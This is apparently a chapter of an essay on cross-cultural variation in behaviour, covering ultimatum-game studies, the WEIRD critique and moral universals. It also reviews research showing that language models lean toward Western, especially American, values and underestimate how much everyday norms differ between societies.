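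Arunkumar and colleagues list behavioural evidence that literacy improves awareness of speech sounds, verbal memory, face recognition, the ability to tell mirror images apart and even scores on a non-verbal reasoning test. These are more effects than the Vai study would suggest. But they are all skills, and we can't tell from them whether someone who can read will share meat, forgive an insult or obey an elder. Most of the evidence on conduct comes from comparisons between ways of life.

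### Dividing money in fifteen societies

The ultimatum game is one way to compare how people treat one another. A researcher gives one player a sum of money, often a day's wage or more, and asks how much of it to offer a second player. Neither learns who the other is, and they play only once. If the second player accepts the offer, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, and the first, expecting this, would offer as little as possible.

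But students in industrial societies usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent and often refuse low offers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the same game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries. Mean offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every offer, however small. Some of the Au and Gnau in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there puts the recipient under an obligation.

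An offer alone does not reveal a motive. If the sum is *S*, the offer is *x* and the chance that the responder accepts is *a*(*x*), the proposer can expect to earn

*E*(*x*) = (*S* − *x*) × *a*(*x*).

Suppose responders always accept an offer of half but accept a fifth only 60 per cent of the time. A proposer dividing 100 units would earn 50 by offering half and an average of 80 × 0.6 = 48 by offering a fifth, so a selfish proposer would offer half for fear of rejection. In most of the fifteen societies, however, proposers offered more than the amount that would have maximised their earnings, so fear of rejection cannot explain all their generosity.

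Age, sex and wealth did not explain the differences between individuals. Two features of the societies explained about two-thirds of the variation in average offers: how much people gained by working with others outside the family, and how much they bought and sold in markets. Lamalera's whalers need large crews and have detailed rules for dividing a whale, while Machiguenga families can largely provide for themselves. People plausibly drew on everyday life when deciding how to play. The Orma of Kenya, for example, recognised a related game as a version of *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools and roads.

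That first analysis had only fifteen data points, and the fieldworkers had ranked the societies on both features by judgment. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues ran a second round with a more objective measure, the share of its food that a household buys. People who bought more of their food again made more equal offers, as did followers of world religions such as Islam and Christianity, and people in larger communities punished low offers more. Researchers have since had language models play these games.

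Critics doubt that the differences are typical of whole societies. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) ran a different cooperation game in 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. The villages differed from one another about as much as separate societies had in earlier studies. Studies usually sample only one or a few villages per society, so their results may reflect those villages more than the society's culture.

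Others doubt that an anonymous game measures everyday generosity. Polly Wiessner's *Experimental Games and Games of Life among the Ju/'hoan Bushmen* (2009) compares how the Ju/'hoansi played such games with their ordinary exchanges. Ju/'hoan people decide what to give, and to whom, based on their relationships, which anonymity is designed to exclude. People whose sharing depends on such ties may therefore look stingy in the game.

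The range of offers therefore shows that people from different societies respond differently to the same rules, but not which societies are kinder. That difference is enough for the argument about lives missing from the training text, because a model trained on text by people who buy most of their food would have little basis for predicting either an offer of 26 per cent or the refusal of an offer of 60 per cent.

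### The case that WEIRD people are unusual

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the games as part of a wider argument in *The weirdest people in the world?*. They noted that 96 per cent of the samples in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12 per cent of the world's population. They compared results in four steps: industrial with small-scale societies, Western with other industrial societies, Americans with other Westerners, and American students with other Americans. In areas including fairness, moral reasoning, visual perception and ideas of the self, the WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) group was often at one end of the range. They concluded that this group is among the worst populations to use for generalising about people.

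Their first example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. In a study from the 1960s, American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers from the Kalahari were hardly fooled. One explanation is that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to read corners as cues to distance. The Chennai experiment does not test this, because its illiterate participants also lived among such buildings.

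Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, argue against that explanation on other grounds. Some animals respond to the illusion, it works with curves instead of straight lines, and children born blind see it soon after surgery gives them sight. If Amir and Firestone are right, the most famous example of a deep perceptual difference probably came from how researchers ran the original tests.

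Several replies to the 2010 paper accepted that people differ but questioned what the differences mean. Baumard and Sperber, in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments* (2010), pointed out that a test that seems natural to students may puzzle other people, so people with the same dispositions can give different answers. Luria's questions about bears have the same problem. Danks and Rose, in *Diversity in representations; uniformity in learning* (2010), argued that people everywhere may learn in the same way but form different beliefs because their experiences differ. That would preserve the idea of a shared human psychology, but it would not help a model trained on text, because text records what people learned at least as much as how they learned it.

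The largest direct test suggests that many psychological effects are similar across societies. For *Many Labs 2* (2018), Klein, Vianello and colleagues repeated 28 experiments with more than 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the effects appeared again. Each effect tended to appear either everywhere or nowhere, with little difference between more and less WEIRD samples. But the participants were largely students and internet users. All of them could read the questions and lived in societies with schools, wages and states. The study is good evidence against large differences between students in Ohio and Hong Kong, but it doesn't show whether a Machiguenga farmer would respond as they do.

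### Rules that nearly every society shares

A narrow sample would matter less if societies differed only in detail. The anthropologist Donald Brown argued in *Human Universals* (1991) that they share a common core. He surveyed traits for which he knew of no exception in the ethnographic record, including gossip, jokes, gifts, mourning, food sharing, a distinction between right and wrong, and a preference for one's own kin. Brown also included basic logical notions such as "not", "and" and "same", which fits the villager's valid inference about cotton better than it fits Ong's account of oral thought.

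Some items on the list are too general to predict much. Everyone shares food, but in one society a hunter's parents-in-law may have first claim on the meat, and in another the owner of the arrow may divide it. Brown was concerned with what people have in common, and descriptions that general omit such differences.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a more precise prediction, that people everywhere regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. They searched ethnographies of 60 societies, which others had already chosen to represent different cultural regions, and coded every passage in which one of these behaviours counted as good or bad.

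Of the 962 such judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where a source described open theft as admirable because it displayed dominance. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, later used a computer to search ethnographies of another 196 societies for words connected with the seven rules, and again found most of the rules in most places.

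Researchers found only one reversal, which is strong evidence against the idea that morality differs without limit. If societies had approved and disapproved of these behaviours at random, about half the judgments would have gone each way.

The main objection is that outsiders wrote the sources. An anthropologist brought up to admire courage and gratitude may notice those virtues first and translate local words into familiar ones. Missionaries and officials had further reasons to record respect for authority. The people described could seldom correct the account. Such bias could inflate the agreement, but two things limit it. The sample includes only societies where at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived for over a year. And anthropologists have usually built their reputations by reporting unfamiliar customs, so they would have had good reason to report a society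 that despised bravery or gratitude.

A more serious weakness is that the method would rarely detect indifference, because an ethnographer is unlikely to write that people have no view on deference. The 961 recorded judgments show whether people approved or disapproved, but not how they rank the rules when two conflict. Societies that approve of both loyalty to kin and fairness can still disagree about a man who gives his brother a job over a better candidate.

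The study also does not establish who counts as kin, group or superior, or how closely people follow their rules. Offers in the ultimatum game can range from 26 to 58 per cent of the sum among people who all approve of fair division. A model trained on recent forum posts would probably learn all seven rules correctly, but it would be more likely to misjudge what they require of a particular person in a particular camp.

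### Living foragers and the deep past

Both the games and the ethnographies cover people who lived in the last two centuries or so. Foragers such as the Ju/'hoansi often stand in for Palaeolithic people, a tempting substitution because they hunt and gather, live in small groups and discourage anyone from acting superior.

But living foragers have a history too. Edwin Wilmsen argued in *Land Filled with Flies* (1989) that people in the Kalahari had dealt with herders and traders for centuries, and that many foraged because they were the poorest members of a regional economy. Other anthropologists, including Richard Lee, replied that contact varied by place and that some groups stayed largely independent. Even on Lee's view, a forager in 1960 might own iron tools, know herders and have to deal with colonial officials, whereas nobody in 30,000 BC lived among farmers or states.

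A further difficulty is that farmers took over much of the best land, so the foragers whom anthropologists could visit mostly lived in places farmers did not want, such as deserts, dense forests and the Arctic. Porter and Marlowe (2007), in *How Marginal Are Forager Habitats?*, compared plant growth in the areas where foragers and farmers lived and found a smaller gap than this suggests. However, plant growth is a poor measure of the food available from salmon rivers and shellfish beds, which supported some of the largest foraging communities on record.

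Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that ancestral societies were probably diverse, rather than uniformly small, mobile and equal. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly by fishing, yet they had a ruler, social classes and permanent towns. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast had hereditary ranks and slaves. Singh and Glowacki argue that people in rich Pleistocene habitats could have organised themselves in similar ways.

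The physical evidence is consistent with this but doesn't show how common it was. A few Pleistocene burials contain thousands of ivory beads, which could reflect inherited rank or a community's grief. The sea has also risen by about 120 metres since the last ice age, covering many of the coasts where large settlements would have been most likely.

This uncertainty undermines claims to know that prehistoric people behaved unlike us, since the evidence for the differences comes from living groups. It also weakens the case for filling the gap by giving a model more ethnographies of the Ju/'hoansi, because those ethnographies describe one way of foraging, in one dry region, in the twentieth century.

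### Inferring psychology from old texts

Direct written evidence exists for the past few thousand years, and a field called historical psychology tries to measure attitudes from it. Its simplest method is to choose words that express an attitude and count them over time. In *The rise of prosociality in fiction preceded democratic revolutions in Early Modern Europe*, Martins and Baumard (2020) counted words about cooperation and dominance in English and French plays. In both countries, the cooperative words became more common before the democratic revolutions.

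Another method assigns each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to American text from each decade. The adjectives closest to Chinese surnames included "barbaric" and "irresponsible" around 1910, and "inhibited" by 1990. These adjectives reflect what American writers associated with Chinese people, but they aren't evidence of how Chinese immigrants behaved.

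Both methods have pitfalls. The meanings of words can change over time, and so can the mix of books in a library. If scientific works make up a growing share of the books, words such as "analysis" become more common even if nobody thinks more rationally. In the second method, frequent words also tend to be placed near pleasant ones for purely statistical reasons.

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, used the founding dates of bishoprics to work out how long each region had been under the medieval Western Church, which forbade marriage between cousins. People from regions with longer exposure are now more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. The researchers suggest that the marriage rules broke up large kin groups and so changed how people thought. The pattern is a correlation across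 places that also differ in many other ways, and the psychological measurements are all modern. If the explanation is even partly right, the ways of thinking common in today's corpora developed under particular historical conditions.

Old texts help correct the skew toward recent societies more than the skew toward literate ones. Plays show what playwrights wrote and what paying audiences would watch. The closest source to a servant's own words is usually a court record, such as the published reports of trials at the Old Bailey in London, which run from 1674 to 1913 and include testimony from people who could not sign their names. Even in these reports, a reporter chose which words to keep, and witnesses were speaking to a judge.

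The table sets out what this evidence supports for each trait.

| Trait | Variation among people studied | Non-literate peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Offers in the ultimatum game | Much: means of 26% to 58% | Measured in some living groups, unknown for the past |
| Drawing conclusions from unfamiliar premises | Much, mainly with schooling and how the task is framed | Measured in some living groups, unknown for the past |
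| Rank and inequality | Much, even among foragers | Both kinds existed recently; the prehistoric balance is unknown |
| Approval of helping kin, returning favours and bravery | Little | Outsiders' accounts agree for recent societies; unknown for prehistory |
| Seeing optical illusions | Little with literacy; disputed for way of life | Few tests |
| Which rule wins when two conflict | Probably much, but seldom measured | Mostly unknown |

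## Which living societies language models resemble and misdescribe

If someone asks a chatbot whether it is acceptable to argue at a party, it will usually answer without asking where the party is, and its answer will be closer to some societies' views than to others'. If the user asks how people in Mongolia would judge the argument, the answer can be right or wrong about Mongolians. A model can match a society's views poorly but describe them well, or the reverse. A Canadian anthropologist who has lived in Mongolia might fill in a questionnaire like any other Canadian and still describe Mongolian manners accurately.

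The difference between a model's default and the knowledge it lacks matters to the argument from missing lives. A user can change the default by naming the society they have in mind, but this cannot supply knowledge that the model never acquired. Offers in the ultimatum game also vary widely between societies, which suggests that societies differ enough for a model to get them wrong.

### Answers when nobody names a society

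In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models the questions from the World Values Survey, a survey of adults around the world about religion, family, politics and trust. Interviewers question nationally representative samples of adults, mostly face to face at home. The researchers used the 2017 to 2022 round, which covered 94,278 people in 65 nations after data cleaning. They sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, roughly the number of respondents in each country, and compared GPT's answers with people's on 262 variables.

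GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. But on two of the 20 main dimensions along which the answers varied, GPT was an outlier from every nation.

To test the pattern across countries, Atari and colleagues first measured how closely GPT's answers followed those of each nation *n*:

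*s*(*n*) = correlation, across all questions *q*, between *h*(*n*, *q*) and *g*(*q*).

Here *h*(*n*, *q*) is the average answer of people in nation *n*, and *g*(*q*) is GPT's. They then compared *s*(*n*) with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The correlation was −.70, so GPT tended to answer less like the people of nations that differed more from the United States.

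GPT also took two tests that did not ask about values. One was the triad task, in which people see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that belong together. Choosing hair and beard groups the items by category, while choosing hair and shampoo groups them by use. People in WEIRD societies choose by category more often than others do, whereas Luria's peasant Rakmat grouped things by use. GPT answered 20 such triads in 1,100 runs, and of 31 human populations, its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

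The other test concerned how people describe themselves. When asked to complete sentences that begin "I am", people in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, while people elsewhere more often name roles and relatives. Atari and colleagues had GPT list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence, and it mostly gave personal traits. This comparison is looser than the others, because the human participants described themselves while GPT described an imaginary average person. Still, it suggests that GPT portrays the average person as WEIRD, although most people are not.

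### What the correlation says about training text

Atari and colleagues think the bias most likely comes from training data written mainly by people in WEIRD populations. The −.70 correlation fits that explanation, but also fits several others.

Part of the correlation follows from the distance measure. Muthukrishna and colleagues built the cultural distance scale from earlier rounds of the same World Values Survey. If GPT had answered just like the average American, its similarity to each nation would have fallen almost automatically with that nation's distance from the United States, whatever the reason for its answers. The correlation is therefore good evidence of which nations GPT's answers resemble most, but weak evidence of why they do.

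GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at .69 with the share of people who use the internet, but at .85 with both income per person and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The weaker correlation with internet use may mean that web text is not the whole cause of the similarity, or only that internet use is a crude measure of who writes. Richer countries also have more schooling, more publishers and more people online, and their people tend to give more secular and individualistic answers, so separate correlations cannot show which of these matters.

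Post-training could also produce the pattern. A company that trains its chatbot not to condemn anyone will probably get tolerant answers to questions about divorce or homosexuality. Those answers would resemble Sweden's even if the training text included nothing by Swedes. Atari and colleagues also cite the people whose feedback companies use, and efforts to prevent harmful output, as influences on the answers. The triad results are harder to explain this way, because no company has an obvious reason to discourage a chatbot from pairing hair with shampoo.

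Models from Chinese companies offer a partial check, because different firms post-trained them under a government that requires models to embody socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. They used a questionnaire about moral concerns, such as loyalty and purity, and 19 items from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They first adjusted for each person's or model's tendency to rate everything high or low, so that the comparison reflected which things each rated above others.

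All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values questions, Chinese models leaned towards Americans slightly less than American models did, but the difference was only about a tenth the size of the lean itself. Writing the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, reduced this lean only a little.

This makes American companies' policies less likely to explain the whole bias. The pretraining corpus is not the only other possible explanation, because Chinese developers may have used similar post-training methods or trained on text that American models produced. The moral questionnaire also did not distinguish well between the two countries. On average, Chinese participants' answers were slightly closer to Americans' answers than to those of other Chinese participants. When Haslett and colleagues allowed for this,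 all 20 models still leaned further towards the Americans than the average Chinese answers did.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of post-training more directly. Models answered World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries, with traits such as age or education also specified. Further training on preferences between answers brought no systematic gain in accuracy and did not make accuracy more even between countries. Preferences from human raters generally preserved accuracy better than preferences from other models. Post-training therefore affects how well a model imitates people, but the experiment covered only prompts that named a country, not the answers models give by default.

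A cleaner test would compare one model's answers before and after post-training, with the corpus held fixed. A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions, but Jian and colleagues reduced this problem by recording the probability that a model gave to each answer letter, such as A or B, as its next token. A researcher could use those probabilities to see how much of the American lean was already present after pretraining.

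### Naming the country

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of five GPT models, whose default values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to survey data for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but did not remove the Western lean.

The remaining errors differ in direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports 840 answers from three leading models to personal dilemmas set in ten countries. Compared with the World Values Survey, the advice was too individualistic overall, most of all for Nigeria, but too collectivist for Japan. The paper's proposed explanation is that the models followed a traditional picture of Japan that current survey answers no longer support. If so, older or second-hand descriptions of Japan outweighed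 what Japanese people now say about themselves. The bias was also larger for marriage and gender roles, and it ran the other way for authority at work.

A model needs more than a society's broad values to describe it accurately. Two countries with similar views on religion may still have different norms about eating on a bus.

### Everyday manners in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested knowledge of this kind in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Their human data came from a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. The survey combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, singing, kissing and reading a newspaper, with ten situations each, and participants rated how appropriate each of the 150 resulting scenarios was, from −2.5 to +2.5.

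Eriksson and colleagues then asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario, requesting each estimate five times. They explored GPT-5's results first and used them to form two predictions, which they registered before running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both predictions held for all three models.

A model can go wrong about differences between societies in two ways. Suppose that people in three societies rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 has the order right but makes the societies look too similar. A model that estimates +1, 0 and −1 has the right amount of difference and the wrong order. For the amount, Eriksson and colleagues divided the spread of a model's estimates by the spread of the survey averages:

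compression = SD(model estimates across societies) / SD(survey averages across societies).

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and a value of 1 means the model shows as much difference as the survey. To compare the pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies. They calculated both measures separately for each scenario and averaged the results.

| Model | Compression | Pattern correlation | Average error, in scale points |
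|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | 0.85 |

The differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models as in the survey. Some of the spread in the survey is due to chance, because each average typically comes from only 54 people. After correcting for this, the models' differences were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times as large as the survey's. A similar correction raised the pattern correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40, but they were still weak.

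The models did much better at ranking scenarios within a society, where the correlation between their estimates and survey averages was between .83 and .87. But a model could score well on this measure by giving every society the same sensible ratings, because in most of the world laughing is acceptable at a party and out of place at a funeral. High accuracy for Mongolia is therefore evidence of knowledge about Mongolia only if the model also captures how Mongolians differ from other people.

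Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios with no society named. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to that model's ratings for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia came first and the United States second. But when the researchers compared the defaults with people's actual survey answers, rather than with the models' own picture of each society, the United States ranked only between fourth and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

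The models were no better at estimating change over time. A survey from 2000 to 2003 had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 societies, so Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the ratings from twenty years earlier. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change 56 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right 65 per cent of the time, and the other three models between 46 and 52 per cent. The two surveys questioned different kinds of people, so some of the measured change may not be real.

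### Why richer societies seem easier to describe

The errors were smaller for more developed societies. After Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's general tendency to rate things high or low, the correlation between a model's error and the Human Development Index ranged from −.52 to −.77. Jian and colleagues likewise found that models simulated people from wealthier and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. Models may be more accurate about rich societies because those societies write more text.

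Much of the link in the everyday-norms data may arise because the models exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Within a society, their ratings were spread about 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's. Suppose a model rates one scenario at +2 and another at −2 for every society. If people in a rich country rate them at +1.5 and −1.5, the model is off by half a point on each. If people in a poor country rate them at +0.5 and −0.5, it is off by a point and a half on each. The model then looks three times as accurate for the rich country, even though its ratings reflect no more knowledge of that country than of the poor one.

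In the survey, ratings spread more widely in developed societies, which were also less unusual in what they approved of. When Eriksson and colleagues controlled for both properties, the link with development shrank for GPT-5 from a simple correlation of −0.75 to a standardised coefficient of −0.14. For GPT-5.4 the link changed sign, though this could easily be due to chance.

This adjustment does not rule out bias from the training text. Development and the spread of ratings are so closely related (.71) that 85 societies are not enough to separate their effects. The models may also have learned from text written in rich countries to expect strong contrasts. If so, the adjustment removes part of the bias it was meant to test for. What counts as unusual also depends on the sample, and 38 of the 90 societies belong to a broadly defined West.

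Another of their measures is evidence against a simple Western advantage. It measures how much of a society's difference from the world average a model captures, with 1 meaning all of it. The average for Western societies was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the model. For Asian societies it was higher in every model, between 0.26 and 0.44. The models captured little of what was distinctive about any region, including the one that supplies most of their text.

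### Kissing and reading the newspaper

The models' knowledge varied by behaviour. GPT-5's pattern correlation was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for swearing, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

Survey participants had also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would find it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. Eriksson and colleagues found that models captured the differences between societies better when more participants chose "vulgar". This association was still between .48 and .54 among scenarios on which societies disagreed to a similar extent. Larger shares choosing "inconsiderate" or "senseless" did not predict better performance.

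They suggest that writers discuss differences over vulgar behaviour more openly. A guidebook may well warn visitors against kissing in the street, and a newspaper may report a couple's arrest for it. Hardly anyone writes down how acceptable it is to talk in a given place, because people who live there already know and visitors seldom get into trouble over it. More text from the same people would not necessarily close this gap.

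The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since nobody counted how often training text mentions each behaviour. Models may instead be better at capturing differences over purity, a moral concern that psychologists link with vulgarity. Eriksson and colleagues studied only 15 behaviours, only a few of which scored high on vulgarity, but the result held when they removed each behaviour in turn.

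### Knowledge that a prompt does not bring out

A model may give a weak answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge, fails to express it, or has difficulty turning it into a number. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart from their results.

When the researchers asked about 16 societies in local languages, the models' shortfall in the differences between societies shrank by 22 to 69 per cent, and the pattern correlation rose by .04 to .12. But some of the added differences were between the wrong societies. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the extra variation matched the survey better in only two of the models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner comparison, because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two,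 in English or in Arabic. If a model relies on the language of the question to identify the society, it will have trouble distinguishing two societies that share a language.

*The Culture Within* (2026) examines how models represent countries internally, rather than the answers they give. A model represents each country as a long list of numbers, so researchers can calculate the distance between any two. Across 903 pairs of countries, these distances correlated with differences in World Values Survey answers at between .28 and .54, depending on the model and the part of it examined. Geographic distance correlated with those survey differences at only .25. Models may therefore contain more information about cultural differences than appears in their answers, but even the highest of these correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained. A model could also have learned which countries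 resemble each other without learning how people in any of them behave.

### Synthetic Hadza and Machiguenga

All of this evidence concerns countries and other large populations with at least some people online. Small-scale societies are a harder test, because outsiders wrote most of the text about them. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) tried to imitate six of them with language models: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Aché of Paraguay, the Tsimané of Bolivia, the Machiguenga of Peru and the Yanomami of Brazil and Venezuela.

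For each society, a program searched Google for what characterises the "tribe" and collected the text of the top results. GPT-4 then wrote a cultural profile from the most relevant passages. Common sources were Wikipedia, *National Geographic* and *Nature*. The results for the Hadza also included a blog post on why their way of life is "depression-proof" and a radio story about their gut bacteria. The researchers gave the profile to GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the paper appeared, and told it to answer as a representative member of the society. They report that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave comparable results.

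González Bonorino and colleagues had these prompted models, which they call agents, play the ultimatum game with ten dollars, described as a day's worth of work. The agents answered yes or no to each possible whole-dollar offer 100 times. The table compares their answers with the field results that the researchers compiled. Low offers are those of 10 to 30 per cent.

| Society | Most common offer by people | Offer the agent agreed to make most often | Offers people rejected | Low offers the agent rejected |
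|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 5% | 54% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 60% or 70% | 0% | 68% |
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Yanomami | no data | 50% or 60% | no data | 91% |

The two columns on rejection are not strictly comparable, because people accepted or rejected whatever offers they received, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Even among offers of a fifth or less, the real Machiguenga rejected only one in ten. The agents also turned down some very good offers. The Aché agent refused the entire ten dollars in 31 of 100 runs.

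González Bonorino and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance between their agents and the real societies. The Hadza agent rejected low offers more often than the Machiguenga agent, as the Hadza did in the field. They report the same pattern for the Hadza and Tsimané agents, but their pairwise test found no significant difference between those two. The Aché agent rejected almost as many low offers as the Hadza agent, although the real Aché rejected none.

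The agents did worse in the dictator game, in which the other player has no power to refuse. Real players have to choose some division, so at least one must be acceptable to them. The agents judged each division separately and agreed in only 178 of 6,600 trials. The Yanomami agent, which González Bonorino and colleagues describe as the closest to pure self-interest, agreed to give nothing away in only one of 100 runs. A selfish player would readily agree to that, so the agent's answers are better described as a tendency to say no than as a preference about money.

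Some of the agents' explanations suggest how a profile can mislead. The Hadza agent refused both to offer and to accept six dollars, explaining that an unequal split would violate Hadza egalitarianism. Real Hadza share meat widely, but in the dictator game they most often gave between nothing and a tenth of the money. A summary of Hadza values is a poor guide to how a Hadza person behaves in a stranger's anonymous experiment.

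Where the agents do resemble people, they may be repeating published results. The ultimatum experiments in five of these societies had been in print for two decades, and economists and journalists have discussed them at length, so GPT-3.5's training data probably included accounts of them. The web search could also have added some of the findings to a profile. The Yanomami are the exception, but nobody can check the prediction for them without field data. González Bonorino and colleagues rightly suggest profiling a people whom nobody has tested, recording the agent's answers and only then doing the fieldwork. They also acknowledge that WEIRD authors wrote most of their sources, and propose using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the people themselves.

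### Reading an ethnography

Another way to use the ethnographic record is to give the model the original description. A model that can read ethnographies well might make up for what its training text lacks. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, using 567 accounts of rituals in 73 cultures. Seven models had to identify which of 121 features each account described, such as dancing, fasting or a funerary purpose. Six of them received the text. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, received only details such as the ritual's name, the culture and the author, and could search the web.

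Goodall and colleagues scored the answers against those of expert coders with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the features a model reports that are actually present, and recall is the share of the features present that it reports. If 100 of the accounts mention fasting, and a model reports fasting in 150, of which 50 are correct, its precision is one-third, its recall is one-half, and its F1 is 0.4. The best model did about that well on the main set of 115 features, where average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

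The models did better on features an ethnographer states outright, such as dancing or the purpose of a ceremony, with scores above 0.6 for the best of them. They scored below 0.3 on features a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort or how aroused the participants were. They also tended to report features that were not there, especially in long texts, whereas human coders more often missed features.

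Some of the difficulty lies in the task. Two experts independently coded each account for six further features, which concerned people moving or making sounds in unison. Their agreement averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models did worst where the experts disagreed most. On synchronous dancing the best model matched the experts' level of agreement, but on synchronous singing, where the experts agreed almost perfectly, the best model reached an F1 of only 0.75. Nearly all of the other 115 features had only one coder, so the level of expert agreement on them is unknown.

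Goodall and colleagues suspect that training on mostly Western, English-language text partly explains the models' errors. Their results give this limited support. Scores were somewhat lower for texts about Oceania, but the regional differences were small, and length, vagueness and the number of possible answers also affected scores. Perplexity Sonar did better on European rituals than on others, which suggests that its scores depended on what it could find on the web. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need equally long and dense accounts of familiar events, such as a Lutheran baptism or an American college initiation. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, two were very small, and their prompts included no worked examples, so stronger models with better instructions would probably score higher.

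### The people in the benchmarks

Researchers tested most of these models against human data that has some of the same gaps as the training text. The triad data came from a website, except for the answers of the Mapuche of Chile, whom a researcher interviewed individually. The survey of everyday norms ran online in every society but Benin and Mauritius. Its participants had a mean age of 28, and on average 70 per cent of those in each society were students. Young people and students are probably also over-represented among those who write online.

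This probably matters less for the everyday-norms study than it might seem. On belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality, differences between the samples followed those in nationally representative surveys fairly closely, with correlations of .73 to .85. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students, its estimates matched students' answers hardly any better. But if students around the world are more alike than their grandparents are, the survey understates how much societies differ, and the models, which showed less than half of the measured difference, showed an even smaller share of the real difference.

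The World Values Survey can include people who cannot read, because its interviewers question people in person. But it reports results by country. Tanzania has more than 60 million people, and only about 1,300 are Hadza, so a representative sample of 1,000 Tanzanians would probably include none. A model could match the survey's results perfectly and still be wrong about how the Hadza live.

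## Whether models can represent people of the past

Some researchers hope that language models could answer questions on behalf of people who died a century ago, since nobody can interview them the way researchers can interview the Hadza in Tanzania. If models could do this, it would weaken the third premise of the argument from missing lives, that a model cannot recover how missing people behaved from the old books and histories in its corpus.

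Representing the past can mean three things. In the years before the First World War, writers often attributed beriberi, which is a vitamin deficiency, to a fungal infection. A model may report this belief in modern prose. It may write a paragraph that reads like a medical encyclopedia from 1913. Or it may answer a worried parent as a doctor of 1913 would have, with that doctor's beliefs about diet, infection and what one may tell a patient. The first two abilities are separate, since a history teacher may know the facts but be unable to imitate the prose, and a parodist may imitate the prose but get the period's medicine wrong. Only a model that answers as the doctor would have could stand in for people of the past. This ability is also the hardest to check, because no doctor from 1913 is alive to judge the answers.

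### Facts about 600 past societies

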